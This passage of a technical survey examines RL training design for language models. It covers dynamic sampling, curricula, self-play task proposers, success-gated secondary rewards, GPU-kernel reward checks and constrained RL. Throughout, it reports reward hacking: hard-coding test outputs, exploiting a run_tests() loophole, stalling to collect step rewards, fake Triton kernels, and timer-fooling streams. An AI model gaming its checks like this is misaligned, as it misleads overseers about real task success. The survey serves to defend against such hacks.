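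When only one of 16 attempts passes, that attempt gets a large advantage of √15 ≈ +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26. The group still counts for less than an evenly split one, with a multiplier of 0.24 rather than 0.5 under Bay and Yearick's rule. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multipliers would be 0.06 and 0.25, which would halve the group's influence relative to an evenly split one. Liu and colleagues found in *Tricks or Traps?* that removing the division also made training more stable on easy problems, where almost every attempt passes in most groups.

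Plain GRPO would train on the same group, so dynamic sampling isn't the original cause of this problem. At first the filter increases the number of honest and dishonest mixed groups by the same proportion. Later, as the model masters the tasks it can solve, plain GRPO's updates shrink, but dynamic sampling keeps refilling the batch with groups that are still mixed, and a growing share of these may come from tasks where only cheating works. Once the model cheats on every attempt at a task, the group is uniform and the filter removes it, so the task looks the same as one the model has mastered.

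The most relevant evidence comes from training runs without the filter. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems. The model could hack these problems either through the run_tests() loophole or by hard-coding the outputs of visible example tests. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Onset came earlier in runs that sampled more attempts per task, between 16 and 64. This fits the arithmetic above. At a hack rate of 0.09%, a group of 16 attempts contains a hack 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a group of 64.

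Training on easy tasks first also led to earlier reward hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the order concentrates hard tasks late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with hacks the model has already discovered. This fits a separate finding that easier problems delay reward hacking, but the runs don't isolate this explanation from others.

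The order of tasks matters, whatever the reason. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts how reward for a behaviour on one task changes its frequency on others, and used it to choose four task orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the share of honest correct answers before hacking began was a relative 4.7% higher. Comparing GRPO with and without dynamic sampling in the same environment would show how much the filter itself contributes.

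A lone pass can also be a lucky guess, which is more likely when there are few possible answers. Liu and colleagues removed many problems with "True" or "False" answers from their training data because models reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. A model that guesses on such a problem has a pass rate near 50%, so a group of 16 attempts almost certainly contains both passes and failures, and dynamic sampling keeps it. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems to have integer answers, mainly to make marking reliable, but this also makes guessing correctly much harder.

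### Pass-rate bands and promotion thresholds

A trainer can estimate each task's pass rate beforehand and admit only tasks within a band, instead of waiting for a group of attempts that includes both passes and failures. The estimate is often rough. With a band of 3 to 7 passes in ten attempts, a task whose true pass rate is 50% gets in 89% of the time, one at 20% gets in 32% of the time, and one at 10% still gets in 7% of the time. More attempts per task make the filter more accurate but take more compute. The trainer also has to repeat the estimates during training because pass rates change as the model improves.

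A curriculum with promotion withholds harder tasks until the model's pass rate on the current level reaches a threshold. Few experiments seem to have tested such thresholds directly on language models, but the formula for mixed groups shows what happens at the extremes.

If the threshold is too high, the training signal fades before the model reaches it. With groups of 16, the share of groups containing both passes and failures is 56% when the model passes 95% of the time, 28% at 98% and 15% at 99%. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of the stored answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 97%, and it cannot advance past a 98% threshold unless it learns some of the wrong answers or cheats.

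A low threshold promotes the model to tasks it can hardly ever solve. If its pass rate on the next level is 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no passes and so give no signal. The passes that do occur are much more likely to be cheats than on the previous level. Undetected cheating can cause the same early promotion under any threshold, because cheats count towards the pass rate. Deciding promotion with separate tests that the model can't modify would at least prevent early promotion through cheating.

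Random variation can also promote a model too soon. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model's true pass rate is 40%, and the trainer checks it on 20 attempts. The model has a 24% chance of meeting the threshold by luck on any one check, and a 94% chance of meeting it at least once in ten independent checks. With 200 attempts per check, the chance over ten checks falls to about 3%.

Tasks can also be ranked within each batch instead of being held to a fixed threshold. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach when one model writes problems for another. A problem gets no reward if the second model never solves it or if its solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch. The upper cut-off moves as the second model improves, so it cannot get stuck at a fixed level.

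### Models that write their own tasks

If a model is rewarded for writing tasks that pass a filter, its tasks change in response to that filter. A fixed set of tasks doesn't, though it can be ambiguous or wrongly marked. In systems that generate their own tasks this way, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and training updates both. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model in both roles for programming tasks and runs the code to check the answers.

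The proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate s. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common choice, which is a reward of 1 − s when s is strictly between 0 and 1. This reward is highest when the solver passes only once, which gives 7/8 with eight attempts. If that pass was a cheat or a lucky guess, the proposer gets the highest possible reward for a task the solver can't do. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the proposer a reward of 1 for a programming task if the solver passes some but not all of its tests.

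Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, set the target at one half. Their system trains a proposer and a solver from the same starting model, without any outside problems or answers. The solver answers each proposed question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

r = 1 − 2 |p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, a filter keeps those where 3 to 7 of the ten answers agree with the label, and the solver trains to give the labelled answer.

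This reward measures disagreement, which has causes other than useful difficulty. If the solver guesses on a true-or-false question, the question passes the filter 89% of the time and earns an average reward of about 0.75 before the similarity penalty. A sound question with a numerical answer does equally well if the solver gets it right half the time and its errors are scattered over many wrong numbers. But the label is almost always right for the numerical question and right only half the time for the true-or-false one. A question with two plausible readings can split the solver's answers in the same way.

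Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy over three rounds, sampling 200 questions per round and taking GPT-4o's answers as correct. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. The labels come from a majority vote, which is less reliable on harder questions, so the falling accuracy doesn't prove that the proposer learned to write ambiguous ones. The effect on the solver is similar in either case, because by the third round more than a third of the labels reward it for a wrong answer.

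R-Zero still improved its models at first. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. The falling label accuracy is a plausible reason for the decline, though these results alone can't rule out others.

Removing the band filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also removes badly posed questions, since very low agreement among answers often means that the question is ambiguous. It does remove such questions when the answers vary widely, but it keeps those whose answers split about evenly between two options, because they fall inside the band.

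*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) later found the same decline in VisPlay, a related system for questions about images, where label accuracy fell from 72% at first to 61% after three rounds. One half may also be the wrong target even when the answers are reliable. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate in the Absolute Zero system, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that such a reward measures only how confused the solver is. The paper aims to teach tool use, and a confusing question may not require tools.

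### Checks that helped

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of a check on proposed tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both a proposer, which writes short Python programs, and a solver, which predicts what the programs print. The proposer's reward rose as the solver's success rate fell. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if both runs finished without error and gave the same output. With the gate off, any response in a readable format entered the pool.

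Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts, and based the proposer's difficulty score on either the real output or the proposer's claimed answer. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one integer output. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

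| Proposer's difficulty score uses | Solver's reward depends on | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
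| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run failed without the gate, even when the reward came from real execution. The proposer had filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random hash values, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects. Nobody can reliably predict such output, so these programs count as difficult. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. An uninformative reward explains a lack of progress better than a fall from 14% to almost zero, which suggests that the ambiguous tasks also reinforced some harmful habit.

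The solver failed differently when its reward depended on agreement among its attempts. Within about 200 steps, the attempts agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. This also happened in the artificial language, so ambiguous output can't be the only cause. It happened faster when the proposer's score used real outputs, apparently because cleaner programs made it easier for the attempts to converge on the same wrong answer.

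The gate had to be fairly strict. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate let through 20% of the programs that failed the check, but it was 0.004 when the gate let through 40%. At 40%, a broader average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value, so a trainer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. Problems appeared in the training data at a much lower leak rate, with a 5% leak raising the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44.

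Running a program twice is also a limited test. A program that prints one of two outputs with equal probability, independently on each run, passes half the time. With five runs, it would pass about 6% of the time.

Even with the strict gate, the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because there were too few new problems of the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues recommend periodically adding tasks from outside. *D²Evo* (2026) similarly gives its proposer real problems of medium difficulty as examples, to keep it from drifting towards trivial or unsolvable questions, although the labels still come from majority votes.

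The trainer doesn't need a vote when a program can compute the answer. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution* starts from a structured description of an image. A second model checks the description claim by claim, and templates then generate the questions and calculate the answers from it. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) sends each proposed optimisation problem to standard solving software and gives the proposer a lower reward if its own code doesn't reproduce the result. The reward is also higher for problems with an informative structure, and it performed better than a reward based on the solve rate.

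A task can have a correct answer and still teach the model little. Bailey and colleagues trained a proposer and a solver on theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a compiler checks every proof, so a false proof can't earn a reward. The proposer still exploited the solve rate by writing long theorems whose conclusions joined several alternatives with "or". These theorems were hard enough to earn a high reward but did little to help the solver with the 3,323 target problems. Without a further check, their share rose to over 80%.

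Their remedy was a third model, the Guide, which scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target. For problems within the permitted range of solve rates, the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by 1 − s. With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to the share in the target problems. A curve fitted to the results predicts that the full system would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. This gain is well above the 1.1% by which the estimate varied when Bailey and colleagues left out part of the data.

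The Guide is also a gate, and the proposer trains against it. Over the 200 rounds of the main run, the Guide's scores stayed high and the theorems did not degenerate. But Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reading the problems generated in a long trial run, and told it to mark down the flaws they had found. A proposer that trained for longer, or on another subject, could find flaws that those instructions don't cover.

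## Paying secondary rewards only when the main task succeeds

Choosing tasks carefully doesn't help if the model fails at nearly all of them. In that case, trainers often add smaller rewards for things the model can already do, such as following a format, calling a tool correctly or reasoning in clear steps. These secondary rewards provide a training signal long before the first success, but they also let the model raise its reward without succeeding at the main task.

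*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-scale training runs, describes a common case from mathematics. The model gets a small reward for putting its answer in the required box and a larger one for getting the answer right. It soon boxes an answer every time, while its accuracy stays near zero. GRPO limits the damage, because a reward that every attempt receives cancels out of the advantages. A reward that the model can collect again at every step is more dangerous, because one attempt can always collect more of it than another.

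A gate on success removes this option by changing the total reward from a plain sum to

R = R_main + g × R_secondary

where g is 1 if the attempt meets a condition on the main task and 0 otherwise.

### How step rewards make stalling pay

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, compared the two formulas on software repair. An agent had at most 15 turns to fix a bug in a code repository and had to call a Submit tool to hand in its patch (its set of changes). The main reward depended on the outcome:

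- −2 if the agent never called Submit
- −1 if it submitted an empty patch
- 0 if its patch failed the tests
- 10 if its patch passed

Each turn could also earn 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 if the tool ran without an error, and 0.2 for using the command line, the editor or Submit, or 0.1 for a web search. A valid command therefore earned 0.4 even if it did not help fix the bug.

The next table shows some totals, assuming that step rewards add up over the turns, as Sun and colleagues' description implies. The gate here opens for any non-empty patch.

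| Behaviour | Rewards simply added | Step rewards gated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs harmless commands for 15 turns and never submits | +4 | −2 |
| Submits an empty patch on turn 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch on turn 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Submits a correct patch on turn 5 | +12 | +12 |
| Makes a pointless edit and submits it on turn 15 | +6 | +6 |

If the rewards are added together, a five-turn attempt with probability p of fixing the bug gets an average reward of 2 + 10p. Stalling gets 4, so attempting the fix is better only if p is above 20%. In this experiment, the model's p started at about 0.2%.

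Suppose that in a group of four attempts, two stall, one submits an empty patch on turn 5, and one submits a failing patch on turn 5. When the rewards are simply added, GRPO gives each stalling attempt an advantage of +0.96, the empty patch −1.35 and the failing patch −0.58. With the gate, each stalling attempt gets −0.76, the empty patch −0.15 and the failing patch +1.68.

The last row of the table shows that, even with the gate, an agent that can't fix the bug maximizes its reward by filling its turns with harmless commands and then submitting a meaningless change.

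### Gated Reward Accumulation

Sun and colleagues call their method Gated Reward Accumulation. Every reward has a priority and a threshold, and if a reward falls short of its threshold, all lower-priority rewards become zero. The outcome reward has the highest priority, with a threshold of 0. The format reward comes next, so a badly formatted action also forfeits that turn's tool rewards. As printed, the formula sets lower-priority rewards to zero when the outcome reward is less than or equal to its threshold, which would deny those rewards to failing patches too. The accompanying explanation denies them only to missing and empty patches, and the table above follows the explanation.

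They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first to imitate about 3,000 attempts by the larger model DeepSeek-V3, then with up to 100 steps of GRPO. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, and kBench-50, which has 50 Linux kernel crashes. All figures are percentages of attempts.

| Training | SWE-bench: submitted | SWE-bench: changed the repository | SWE-bench: resolved | kBench: submitted | kBench: changed the repository |
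|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| Added, 25 steps | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Added, 50 steps | 12.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Added, 75 steps | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Added, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Gated, 50 steps | 79.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 | 86.0 | 42.0 |
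| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 |

When the secondary rewards were simply added to the outcome reward, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent learned to stall, as the calculation predicts, by repeating `grep` searches until it ran out of turns.

The gate prevented this, and the share of attempts that ended in a submission rose from 47.6% to 93.8%. But the model did not learn to fix bugs. It resolved 0.2% of the issues before reinforcement learning and at every later measurement. None of the models in the table resolved any of the kBench crashes.

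Most of the extra submissions were also empty. At step 75, only 22.4% of attempts on SWE-bench had changed the repository, so at least 71% were submitted with no changes, and those never passed the gate. By step 100, the share that changed the repository was lower than before reinforcement learning. On kBench, however, it rose from 12% to 42% by step 75.

The outcome reward itself probably caused the rise in submissions. If none of four attempts changes the repository and one calls Submit, the rewards are −2, −2, −2 and −1. The empty submission then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct solution would get in a group of failures. Once the gate had removed the gain from stalling, the easiest remaining improvement was to go from −2 to −1 by calling Submit.

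### A gate for a search agent

Verma's book describes a case in which the main reward is easier to earn. A 4-billion-parameter agent answers questions using a search tool. Its main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. The agent gets a bonus when the words of its answer appear in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

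When Verma added these together, the training reward was about 0.50 at step 1,000, and about 88% of answers had support in the retrieved text. But the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen to about 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as its answers grew too long. Doubling the length limit only postponed the collapse to step 1,416.

The replacement was

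R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (bonus − penalties)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate's value is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so it opens gradually. A wrong answer with no overlap earns nothing for being well supported. Verma reports that the agent could no longer gain by getting worse, and that training without the gate survived but gave poorer results.

This formula also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer after a dozen repeated searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one. When Verma trained on F1 alone, with no penalties, the agent made many needless searches and the run collapsed. A later chapter, on agents that fill in web forms, avoids the problem by sorting secondary rewards into three classes. Rules on format, safety and repeated actions apply to every attempt. Rewards for progress require a check of the actual state,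 for example that a field contains the right value and not just that the agent clicked on it. The agent earns rewards for efficiency and a good route only after success or verified progress.

The book also warns that if F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate withholds nearly all secondary rewards, and training returns to the cold-start problem those rewards were meant to solve. Verma suggests training by imitation first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

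The evidence comes from one person's small runs. Two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma does not resolve. Runs meant to test the components separately stopped early or never started. The results are better evidence for using a gate than for any estimate of how much it helps.

### Step scores that act only when every attempt fails

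*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the condition to avoid the cold start. Its secondary reward comes from a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step of a solution. These step scores supply the missing training signal only when every answer in a group is wrong. They are not used when every answer is right, or when the group contains both right and wrong answers, in which case training is ordinary GRPO.

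A gate that requires a correct answer would withhold secondary rewards from every attempt on many problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had no correct attempts on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset, and it still had none on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO through the data.

For a solution with S steps and scores r_1 to r_S, VeriGate credits step j with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, c_j = r_j + … + r_S, so a step gets credit for the quality of later steps as well as its own. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

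The next table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged here over the six mathematics tests that Agrawal and colleagues used. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not use step scores.

| Training signal | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, always on | 10.0 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, gated | 26.7 |
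| VeriGate's step-by-step credit, always on | 21.7 |
| VeriGate's step-by-step credit, gated | 27.8 |

The gate made a large difference to both ways of using the scores. VeriGate's advantage over training without step scores is much smaller, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but the larger model's absolute gain is 1.6 points. On one test of 30 problems, the model solved three instead of two, which enters the average as a 50% gain.

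Training directly on the multiplied scores led to reward hacking. Step scores rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. These solutions averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 on a second one that was not. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 on the first model and 0.14 on the second, so their scores fell less under independent evaluation. But correct answers were about equally rare, at 1.6% for VeriGate and 1.7% for the other method.

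A policy gains nothing by failing on purpose to trigger the step scores, because the advantages average to zero over the steps of a group. The greater risk is that training gets stuck. If the process reward model gives high scores to a style that leads to wrong answers, the group keeps failing and the step scores keep driving the updates. This is most likely on hard problems. On the harder DAPO-MATH dataset, 82.9% of problems had no correct attempt at the start, and the process reward model's scores also agreed least with correctness on that dataset.

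Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a stylistic habit shifts or rescales all the sums c_j in a group equally. The proof doesn't cover a habit that adds the same amount to every step's score, because early steps and longer solutions then gain more. Summing can also favour longer solutions over better ones. If a three-step solution scores 0.9 on every step and a six-step one scores 0.5 on every step, the first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of +1.51, against +1.14 for the first step of the shorter one. Both final steps get negative advantages, even the one that scored 0.9.

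### When the correctness check is the weak point

When a secondary reward depends on success at the main task, a flawed test for success can let a model collect the reward without succeeding. The clearest examples come from GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on graphics processors. In a typical task, the model receives working code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster kernel that gives the same results. The model is rewarded for speed only if the kernel is correct, since a kernel that gives wrong results can be very fast.

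Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, use the reward

R = C + C × speedup

where C is 1 if the code passes the correctness check and 0 otherwise, and the speedup is the ratio of the old running time to the new one, capped at 3. A copy of the original code passes the check and runs at the original speed, so without a further rule it would earn 2 out of a possible 4.

AutoTriton's developers tried to exclude such copies from this earlier model's output by rewarding code only if it contained "@triton.jit", the marker for a kernel written in the Triton language. The model learned to write a marked kernel but never call it, leaving the calculation to PyTorch. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model on the first level of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel tasks, about 10% of its answers were still hacks.

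The repaired test environment runs each program in both training and evaluation mode, records which Triton kernels actually start, and marks the program as incorrect if it executes none in either mode. Running both modes matters because one program skipped the real computation only in the mode used for timing.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack from its own training, including a custom kernel that only copies a result PyTorch has already computed. A check based only on launch records would accept this kernel even though it does no useful work.

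In *Kevin* (2025), the trainers kept adding text rules as the model found new ways to cheat. The model copied the PyTorch code, so they gave zero reward to any program containing "torch.nn" or "torch.nn.functional". When it wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, they banned "try" and "except". When it inherited the original code under a new name, they banned "pass". These rules reject legitimate programs that use common Python keywords, but they allow a call to torch.relu, which does the same job as one of the banned functions without containing any banned text.

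A model can also game the timer. In *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model created extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the processor, and the timer reported an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster. *MusaCoder* (2026) treats "anomalous speedups" as failures, but such a rule could reject genuine results. The same CUDA-L1 model achieved a genuine 64-fold speedup by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation. A large speedup is a good reason to inspect a program but doesn't prove that the program cheats. A timer that waits for all streams to finish would prevent the stream hack without rejecting the genuine result.

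Even when the correctness check is accurate, a model can earn reward for trivial changes. Liu and colleagues describe programs that move one minor operation, such as a sum, into a custom kernel and leave the rest unchanged. These programs are correct and earn a reward of about 2. A more ambitious kernel that would run 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is higher only if its chance of working is above about 80%. In their evaluation of AutoTriton on the second level of KernelBench, 30.6% of kernels were correct and at least as fast as the original, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. They added rewards based on profiling, which measures where a program spends its time, to encourage kernels that address the bottleneck. When their final 14-billion-parameter model also had extra rounds at test time to revise its code, 31.6% of its kernels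 were at least 1.2 times as fast as the original.

### Choosing the gating condition

Under GRPO, a secondary reward behind a strict gate can usually affect training only if at least two attempts in a group pass the gate. If only one attempt succeeds and all the failures score zero, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt the same advantage whatever the size of its bonus. With groups of 16, at least two attempts succeed in 86% of groups when the success rate is 20%, in 19% when it is 5%, and in 1% when it is 1%.

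When every attempt at a task succeeds, the secondary reward alone determines the update for that task, as the bonus for compiling did in the earlier case where every program failed. This is true even of a small bonus for brevity, so the trainer should be content with what the bonus encourages.

A looser condition for the secondary reward is met more often but protects less. Sun and colleagues varied their threshold on SWE-bench Verified. With the gate always open, submissions and changes to the repository both fell to zero after 75 steps. Requiring a fully correct patch avoided the collapse, but both measures improved more slowly than when the agent only had to submit something. At a resolution rate of 0.2%, a gate that requires a correct patch hardly ever opens. For software repair, a useful compromise, not tested in these experiments, might be to require that the patch make at least one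 failing test pass without breaking others.

Partial credit that doesn't depend on the main task succeeding is safer when it rewards a necessary step and the model can earn it only once. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives partial credit because correct kernels are rare early in training: 0.4 for a kernel that compiles, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) reduces the penalty for a wrong kernel in proportion to the tests it passes, and rewards speed only if the kernel passes them all. Unlike the step rewards for shell commands, neither reward grows when the model repeats an easy action.

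The condition also has to cover whatever the secondary reward encourages the model to skip. A speed bonus rewards leaving out work, so the check must confirm that the new kernel did the computation and gives correct results on many inputs. Li and colleagues used 1,000 random inputs after finding that the five used in earlier work were too few. If short code earns a bonus, the tests need to include rare cases, because the model can shorten its code by not handling them.

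## Choosing a hard cut-off or a gradual one

A trainer who wants faster kernels has to decide how the reward should depend on speed. A pass/fail rule gives 1 to every correct kernel that reaches a threshold, say twice the original speed, and 0 to the rest. A capped score rises in proportion to the speedup until the threshold, then stays flat. A gradual score keeps rising past the threshold, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The one in the table is s/(s + 2) for a speedup of s, which gives half credit at the threshold. The table applies all three rules to the same five correct kernels, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

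| Speedup | Pass/fail at 2 | Capped at 2 | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (−1.22) | 0.5 (−2.00) | 0.20 (−1.71) |
| 1.9 | 0 (−1.22) | 1.9 (+0.37) | 0.49 (−0.11) |
| 2.0 | 1 (+0.82) | 2.0 (+0.54) | 0.50 (−0.04) |
| 3.0 | 1 (+0.82) | 2.0 (+0.54) | 0.60 (+0.51) |
| 6.0 | 1 (+0.82) | 2.0 (+0.54) | 0.75 (+1.35) |

Under pass/fail, a kernel with a 1.9-fold speedup, just short of the twofold threshold, earns no more than one that runs at half the original speed, and a sixfold speedup earns no more than a twofold one. The capped score rewards progress up to the threshold but not beyond it, so only the gradual score ranks all five kernels.

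A policy can still learn under a hard cut-off if some of its attempts cross the line. Policy-gradient methods average over many attempts, and the chance of crossing changes smoothly as the policy changes. If the policy's kernels vary around 1.9, some will cross and training can reinforce them. If they all fall between 0.5 and 1.2, every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so there is no update.

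The jump also magnifies measurement error. If the timer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a kernel with a true speedup of 1.9 passes 16% of the time, and one at exactly 2.0 passes half the time. Under the gradual score, an error of 0.1 near the cut-off changes the reward by only about 0.01.

Capping the score is useful because it limits the reward from a false measurement. The stream hack that the timer recorded as an 18-fold speedup would get 0.90 under the gradual score, more than any legitimate kernel in the table. Under the capped score, it would get 2.0, the same as a kernel that just reaches the threshold.

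### Why training settles at a limit

A limit on cost is another hard cut-off. In constrained reinforcement learning, the trainer looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost, such as collisions, energy or computing time, is at most d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, then every best policy within the limit has an average cost of exactly d.

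The proof mixes two policies. Suppose a cautious driving policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 15, the reckless policy with the highest reward earns 30 at a cost of 65, and the limit is 25. Using the reckless policy in one episode out of five costs 15 + 0.2 × 50 = 25 on average and earns 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14. A mixture like this improves on any policy whose cost is below the limit, so no such policy can be the best. The limit applies to the average cost, so an occasional episode at a cost of 65 doesn't break it. A trainer who can't tolerate such episodes needs a limit on the cost of each episode.

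Fan and colleagues also estimate how much reward a small increase in cost brings. If g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, a small step along g_c changes reward by about ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² per unit of added cost. Reward rises when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions.

Real training can stop short of the limit. On a simulated navigation task, two existing methods settled well inside it. Fan and colleagues' proposed method, which adds an explicit push towards the limit, stayed closer to it and earned more reward. The theorem therefore describes where a strong optimiser would end up, but doesn't guarantee that every run will get there.

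If a policy's measured cost is exactly at the limit, its true cost exceeds the limit whenever the measurement is too low, so the trainer needs a margin. If the measurement is an average over n episodes whose costs have standard deviation σ, its standard error is σ/√n. With σ = 20 and n = 100, the standard error is 2. To be 95% confident that the true cost is at most 25, the trainer should require a measured cost of at most about 25 − 1.64 × 2 = 21.7.

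This margin relies on errors averaging out, but optimisation tends to prevent that because it favours actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both cost 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found this bias in two standard methods. The learned cost estimates were consistently below the true costs measured over 1,000 episodes. They identify this underestimation as a key reason why policies break their limits during training.

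Adding a constant to the estimates was not a reliable remedy. Gao and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 15. All three reduced performance, and 5 led to more violations than 3. One likely reason is that a constant raises the cost of every state equally, so it doesn't change which actions have the lowest estimated cost. Their method adds cost only near states that have already proved unsafe and adjusts the amount to the measured error. It reduced violations while keeping reward similar to that of other methods.

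A trainer can avoid this bias by measuring cost on fresh episodes instead of using the learned estimate. If only the learned estimate is available and it is 3 too low, the target in the example drops from 21.7 to 18.7.

### Which simulated drivers get a safety label

Gates can also decide which training examples carry a label. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) describes CNeVA, a traffic simulator for testing self-driving cars. An engineer can request that its simulated drivers be safer, keep to the road, drive more slowly or accelerate more gently. Each driver in the recorded traffic used for training gets a score on each of these four qualities, and the model learns to generate movements that match a requested score. To test the safety control, Lu and colleagues generated traffic with and without a request for more safety, using the same random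 noise, and measured how much the safety score rose.

In an earlier version, a driver got a safety label only if its clearance from another road user fell below 5 metres or its time to collision fell below 6 seconds. Most drivers met neither condition, so the model had few examples from which to learn safety. The new version labels every driver and multiplies each risk by

exp(−c/2) × exp(−t/3)

where c is the clearance in metres and t the time to collision in seconds. A risk at 1 metre and 1.5 seconds keeps 37% of its weight, while one at 5 metres and 6 seconds keeps about 1%.

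The safety-steering measure was +0.21 ± 0.22 with the hard thresholds and +0.66 ± 0.10 with exponential decay. Lu and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the two rules label different populations of drivers, but they still describe the new response as substantially above the old one. They treat as the relevant contrast that the response is clearly positive with the gradual gate and statistically indistinguishable from zero with the hard one. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because the ranges are standard deviations over five evaluation seeds. The standard error of the hard-gate figure is therefore about 0.10, which puts the figure about two standard errors above zero. The ranges also leave out any variation between training runs. The average position error was 1.11 metres with either gate, so the gradual gate did not make the traffic less realistic.

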